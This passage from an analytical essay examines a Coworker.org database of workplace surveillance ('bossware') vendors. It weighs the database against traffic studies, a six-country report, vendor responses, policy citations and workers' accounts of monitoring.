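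Email addresses are the most worrying item because they make it easy to combine records about a person. At least one platform sent them to as many as six outside companies, including ZoomInfo, which sells data about businesses to sales teams. Some data brokers offer "data append" services that match an email address to a person's name, home address and phone number. The researchers warn of a "shadow 'worker reputation economy'" that follows people from job to job. Their traffic data shows how such an economy could start but doesn't establish that it exists.

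In *Meta and Google get data from the app your boss uses*, an article in The Verge, Feiner quotes Deputy's chief technology officer, Ciaran Hale, as saying that the researchers had confused marketing cookies on Deputy's public website with its secure employee application. Stephanie Nguyen, who led the study, answered that her team had followed a worker's path from deputy.com through the login, and that names, emails and company names were sent out whenever anyone used the application.

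The totals for all nine platforms give each of them some support. The researchers found 104 cases of sharing through web browsers and 39 through mobile apps, with some overlap. The higher browser count is what one would expect if website marketing tools caused much of the sharing, but cookies on a public website cannot explain the 39 cases in the apps. In a separate email quoted by Northeastern Global News, Hale wrote that the "vast majority" of the information Deputy shares with its vendors is non-identifiable, which implies that some of it does identify people.

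Time Doctor first sent the researchers a reply written by a chatbot. A spokesperson later told Feiner that the company uses Meta's tools for its own advertising but shares no activity records, screenshots or web usage with advertising platforms or data brokers. Most of the researchers' findings are compatible with this. They don't list screenshots or keystrokes among the data that reached outside companies, so Time Doctor could have sent a worker's name to Facebook without sending screenshots. The "web pages visited" in their findings are harder to reconcile with the denial, unless they were only pages on the platform's own site.

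The vendor When I Work asked the researchers to send their findings again, and Hubstaff promised to reply by the end of the day the study came out. The other five vendors did not respond.

The sample is small, and the researchers chose widely used products instead of a random sample. Deputy and When I Work are mainly for scheduling and timekeeping, and the nine do not include Teramind or Veriato, whose software collects much more. Testing traffic from a user's device also misses anything a vendor later sends from its own servers. The true amount of sharing could therefore be higher. Nobody knows what the recipients did with the data. Northeastern University's *Future Research* lists as open questions whether data brokers buy workplace data, what they pay for it and how they mix it with consumer data.

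For Negrón's argument, this means it is now well established that nine products transfer identifying data, but not that the data is sold. The word "commodity" fits Argyle, which sells access to employment records, better than it fits a scheduling app with Facebook's advertising code on its login page.

### Privacy policies against measured traffic

The study also tests the method behind the database. Only two of the nine vendors, Hubstaff and Time Doctor, named any of the companies that receive data, and both left out some that the researchers found in the traffic. Anyone relying on published policies, as Coworker.org did, would have rated these two the most open of the nine and still had an incomplete list of where their data went. This error would usually make vendors look better than they are, so Negrón's database probably understates how many products share data.

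The two projects' figures, 22 percent (two out of nine) and Negrón's 35 percent, are not directly comparable because the first requires naming the recipients, which is a stricter test than publishing any information at all. A better check would compare the measured traffic with the database's entries for the same products, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

When I Work appears in Negrón's 2021 report in a passage about Gopuff, which seemed to use the software to assign orders. Workers complained on Reddit that managers could see the tips and gave the best orders to their favorites. Workers could notice unfair assignments, but they had no practical way to discover that the same software was sending names and email addresses to other companies. Negrón hopes that workers' accounts can fill the gaps in public documents. These accounts are good evidence of how a manager uses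 a product, but finding out where the data goes takes a technical test.

### Worker "dossiers" and open employers

In August 2026, Negrón told the Associated Press that artificial intelligence and data science now let employers build extensive "dossiers" on workers, which they can use to punish people or try to predict their behavior. She said the workers with the least power in the labor market "tend to be testing grounds" for more intrusive data collection.

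The technology for such dossiers exists. Veriato's daily score draws on several kinds of monitoring, and Equifax combines employment checks with justice records. It is unknown how many employers keep records this complete. The remark about testing grounds is plausible for warehouse and call-center workers, but products like Veriato's, which scan email and track file transfers, seem aimed mostly at office staff.

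Bussewitz reports that Negrón also said many employers use surveillance tools transparently and involve employee boards in reviewing them, while others rank and score people without their knowledge. She gave no figures for either group. In her 2021 report, Negrón was more critical of employers, writing that they were generally not "attentive stewards" of workers' data, especially in low-wage industries.

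An employer that wants to be open with workers may not know everywhere their data goes. A company that uses Deputy or Hubstaff can explain which hours and locations it records and let an employee board examine the settings. But to give the board a full list of the outside companies that receive the data, it would probably have to test the software's network traffic itself. Its managers' details may be going to the same companies.

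## The 2025 six-country map and who has used the work

Negrón acknowledged in 2021 that her database missed products from outside the United States. Her second map, *Little Tech Goes Global*, covers Mexico, Colombia, Brazil, Nigeria, Kenya and India. Eight other people contributed, including Férdeline, who had built the 2021 table. Rest of World, a news outlet that covers technology outside the West, reported in *My boss is the app* that the researchers audited more than 150 startups and regional companies.

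Neither Coworker.org, in its announcement of the report, nor Rest of World explained how the team chose the companies or what it checked in its audits. An audit could mean reading a privacy policy, as the researchers did in 2021, or testing the software. One finding is that many vendors post copy-and-paste privacy notices while keeping workers' data indefinitely. Anyone can identify copied notices by comparing them, but a researcher needs access to a company's systems or a source inside it to learn how long it really keeps data. If the team only noticed that the policies set no deletion date, it did not establish that the vendors keep data indefinitely.

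The total of 150 companies also can't be compared with the 550 products in the older database, because that database left out the biggest gig platforms and gig work is central to the 2025 report.

Coworker.org mainly claims that small vendors, many of them with Silicon Valley money, sell surveillance tools in countries where the authorities are less likely to stop them. The announcement has no investment totals for the six countries, so the claim about Silicon Valley money has the same weakness as Negrón's American figures. The individual cases are more informative. Some sanitation workers who wore "wellness" devices were fined for resting, a good example of what the report calls surveillance disguised as care. In Mexico and Colombia, some companies visit workers' homes and collect data about their families.

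### Five types of product

Rest of World divides the tools into five types and gives one example of each.

| Type | Example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Timekeeping and attendance | Rankmi (Chile) | Tracks workers by biometrics and location, gives continuous feedback on performance and evaluates job applicants |
| Identity verification | Cincel (Mexico) | Checks biometrics and compares people with government databases and blacklists |
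| Performance and productivity monitoring | Ahgora (Brazil) | Shows managers attendance in real time, tracks productivity and predicts attendance problems |
| Algorithmic management and predictive analytics | Visier | Analyzes personnel data and estimates who may resign |
| Gig and field work tracking | Rappi (Colombia) | Follows delivery workers in real time and can accept orders on their behalf |

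Rankmi comes from a country outside the six, and none of the example vendors is African or Indian. The types also overlap, as the categories in the 2021 database did. For example, Rankmi is listed under attendance but also rates performance and screens applicants.

There is still little evidence of software that predicts union activity. Coworker.org writes that some gig workers are subject to models that do this, and Rest of World lists "unionisation-risk scoring" among the functions of the fourth type, but neither names a product. Visier, the example for that type, predicts resignations, not union activity. Negrón's 2023 letter to the White House also named no product that predicts union activity.

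### Visier's reply

Visier was the only one of the five companies to comment. Its customers include Deloitte, Accenture and Tata Consultancy Services, so its scores could affect many office workers. Andrea Derler, its principal of research and customer value, told Rest of World that the platform only "processes data that organisations load into the platform" and that Visier is not responsible for how anyone uses the results.

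The first part of this is a fair point about data collection. If Derler is right, the employer decides what goes into the system, and Visier, unlike the platforms in the Northeastern University traffic study, does not gather data from workers' devices.

The second part is less convincing. Visier's software calculates the resignation risk, and customers don't load it into the platform, so Visier has a say in which data the score depends on, whether managers see it for named individuals and whether they are warned how often it is wrong. One manager might offer a raise to somebody with a high score, while another might drop that person from the promotion list. The employer is mainly responsible for that decision, but Visier is responsible for the accuracy of the score.

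Managers may also rely on such scores too readily. In the OECD's survey, most managers said algorithmic management tools improved their decisions. A California bill, AB 1018, would divide responsibility more sensibly than Derler does. According to NELP's 2025 description, the bill is meant to have both the developers of such tools and the organizations that use them test for discriminatory results.

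### Latin America as a testing ground

Férdeline told Rest of World that companies use Latin America as a "testing ground" because its governments enforce labor laws less strictly. If a product succeeds there, he said, the company tends to sell it elsewhere, often but not always with more safeguards.

Companies have a reason to do this, but Férdeline gave no example of a product that took this route. The Latin American vendors in the table are poor evidence of this, since a Brazilian company would naturally start in Brazil. Better evidence would be a foreign vendor that launched a product in Colombia before selling it at home. If only the version sold at home asked for workers' consent, that would suggest the vendor had treated Colombian workers as test subjects.

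The claim about weak enforcement of privacy law is easier to believe, because copied privacy notices are what one would expect from vendors that do not think a regulator will read them. Coworker.org names Brazil, Mexico and India as countries that have privacy laws but enforce them weakly, and Rest of World adds Nigeria and Kenya. Neither gives the number of complaints, inspections or fines, so readers cannot rank the countries or tell whether enforcement is improving.

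If enforcement is the main problem, another privacy law would not help much. The problem also extends beyond these six countries. NELP describes most American state labor and civil rights agencies as backlogged and understaffed, and recommends letting workers, unions and worker centers sue employers directly.

### Researchers and policy groups

Munn cites Coworker.org's database in his 2024 study of monitoring software, but only as a contrast to his own map, and he took no data from it. He used a table by Surfshark, a privacy software company, that records whether each product has features such as keylogging, screen monitoring and audio recording. He then looked at every vendor's website, including its screenshots and demonstration videos.

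Munn may have given up on the database too soon. In his conclusion he calls for research into how monitoring companies are financed and organized. The database's investor column would be a good place to start, even though it lacks amounts and dates.

NELP cites the database or the 2021 report in at least five endnotes to its July 2025 policy agenda. Most of these citations are for background, such as the different meanings of "bossware" or a list of tools like mouse trackers and hand scanners. But NELP also cites the 2021 report as its only source for the claim that bossware is widespread through "hundreds of smaller vendors embedded in staffing agencies, temp firms" and specialized platforms. Negrón's database can establish that hundreds of products existed, but it doesn't count the staffing agencies that used them.

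NELP relies on Hertel-Fernandez's survey for the share of workers under surveillance. It also claims that venture capital investors encourage technology that gives employers control without accountability. That claim is close to Negrón's, but NELP cites a Bloomberg item about another author's book.

NELP also thanks about twenty people, including Negrón, for feedback on drafts. This is the best-documented link between her and a policy agenda, although it is not known whether her comments changed any recommendations.

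The University of California, Berkeley, Labor Center's *Bossware Comes to California*, published in October 2026, draws on first-hand accounts that, according to Lansing, the coalition behind it gathered from 25 workers in fields including health care, warehousing, software engineering and cleaning. The report names dozens of platforms, but Lansing mentions no use of Coworker.org's database. The shared subject and the word "bossware" are not evidence of a connection, since the word is older than the database.

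California's four new workplace AI laws bar employers from letting AI alone discipline or fire people, ban AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms and the tracking of workers' emotions, and require more information about layoffs that AI causes. No citation or public statement appears to link them to Negrón's mapping. NELP traces later bills on workplace technology to another source, California's proposed Workplace Technology Accountability Act of 2021. It would have regulated electronic monitoring and automated decisions and required employers to assess their impact.

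### Journalists

Gayathri Vaidyanathan interviewed Negrón and Férdeline for a Rest of World article on the 2025 report. The article summarizes the report and also includes interviews with gig workers and replies from companies.

Carolina Ramírez, who delivers for Rappi, told the outlet that she works 14-hour days to earn a weekly bonus of 100,000 pesos, or about $25. To qualify, workers must turn on a setting that accepts orders automatically, so they cannot decline any. Her account connects a specific feature of the software to the hours she works, a connection that a privacy policy would not reveal.

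The other two interviews are less clear-cut. Godfrey Sanya Wanga, a SafeBoda driver in Nairobi, thought the app had undercharged a passenger but did not ask for more money because he knew it was monitoring him. He lost income, though the passenger may have been glad to avoid an argument about the fare. Carina Trindade, an Uber driver in Porto Alegre, said she felt the app was constantly watching her and noted that it had permission to use her microphone and camera. Uber replied that drivers can choose whether to record trips. An app that has permission to record is not necessarily recording, and the permissions column in the 2021 database has the same limitation.

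People of Color in Tech (2025) then retold the findings from Rest of World, which brought the report to more readers but did not independently check it. It also repeated Rest of World's confusion over the term "Little Tech".

Bussewitz quotes Negrón as an expert in her 2026 Associated Press article but does not cite the database or either report. Negrón advises readers to find out what kinds of surveillance are common in their industry, so they are prepared if an employer confronts them with the results. The database could help them find out, at least as a list of product types, but anyone using it in 2026 would need to check whether a product still exists.

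### The essay with Aiha Nguyen

Negrón and Nguyen's essay for the Stanford Social Innovation Review (SSIR) combines research that their organizations published separately in 2021. Coworker.org looked mainly at the companies selling the technology, while Data & Society's report, *The Constant Boss*, covered what data employers collect and how much workers know about it.

The essay describes one case that a list of products would probably miss. Walmart asked employees to install an app on their own phones to check inventory. The app needed constant access to the camera and location, and it kept sharing information with the employer after work unless the employee remembered to turn it off. The researchers behind the database could have found the permissions on Google Play, but they would have needed an employee to tell them about the sharing after work.

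Negrón and Nguyen want regulators to use existing civil rights and disability law against tools that harm protected groups, and they want foundations to fund worker organizations. They also cite earlier union actions as precedents for other unions. The Teamsters fought automated firings based only on digital monitoring, and UNITE HERE won privacy protections for hospitality workers. The essay does not credit either organization's research.

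The Ford Foundation, where Negrón used to work, sponsored the series that included the essay. It also partnered on a 2023 conference where she discussed bossware with the National Black Worker Center and the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies. According to SSIR's *Bossware Is Coming for You*, Ryan Gerety of the Athena Coalition led the session after interviewing an Amazon worker who was organizing colleagues in St. Louis. Negrón had thanked Gerety in her 2021 report, and NELP later thanked both of them. The work clearly circulated among American labor advocates, but many of them already knew her, so their invitations are weaker evidence of influence than citations from strangers would be.

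### Evidence from workers

Workers can complete Coworker.org's form, *Your Experience with Bossware and Employment Tech*, anonymously, which should help those who fear losing their jobs. But anonymity makes answers harder to check, and people with a complaint are more likely to fill in a form than people without one. The answers could give researchers good leads but not an estimate of how common a practice is. Coworker.org does not appear to have published a summary of the answers.

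Workers' accounts can reveal the unadvertised uses that Negrón wanted to find. Arianna Anaya, a college writing teacher, told Bussewitz that an administrator had used the school's learning software to read her students' papers and her comments on them. Some papers were about abuse and eating disorders. Few people would list homework software as bossware, and the vendor's website would not have revealed this use. The college later did not renew Anaya's contract, though she doesn't know why.

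Workers have also reached policymakers without using Coworker.org's form. NELP quotes a worker's response to the same White House request for comments that Negrón answered in 2023. The worker had to stay on webcam all day except during breaks, while software checked for violations such as pointing a phone at the screen. The employer had not told staff everything that counted as a violation.

Coworker.org has a better model for turning such complaints into evidence. In 2020, workers at Shipt, a grocery-delivery company owned by Target, suspected that a new, undisclosed pay formula had cut their earnings. Coworker.org worked with them and with Dana Calacci, then a doctoral student at MIT, who built a tool that let workers text in screenshots of their pay. The tool extracted the figures, and Calacci compared them with what the workers would have earned under the old formula. More than 200 workers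 took part, and about 40 percent were earning less.

The participants were volunteers, so the share of all Shipt workers who lost money may have been lower. But a pay record is much stronger evidence than an anonymous description, and a worker can check the result against the old formula. The study came before the database and did not depend on it. No union or campaign appears to have said publicly that it used the database to win a contract or a law. The 2025 report covers protests by sanitation workers in India and ride-hail drivers in Nigeria, but nothing suggests that the organizers used Coworker.org's research.

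The Shipt method would be hard to repeat with many of the products in Negrón's maps. Shipt workers had a record of each payment and knew the old formula. An office worker may never see the daily score that Veriato's software produces. Colleagues could compare what happened to them at work, but they couldn't test whether the scores were fair unless the employer or the vendor released them.
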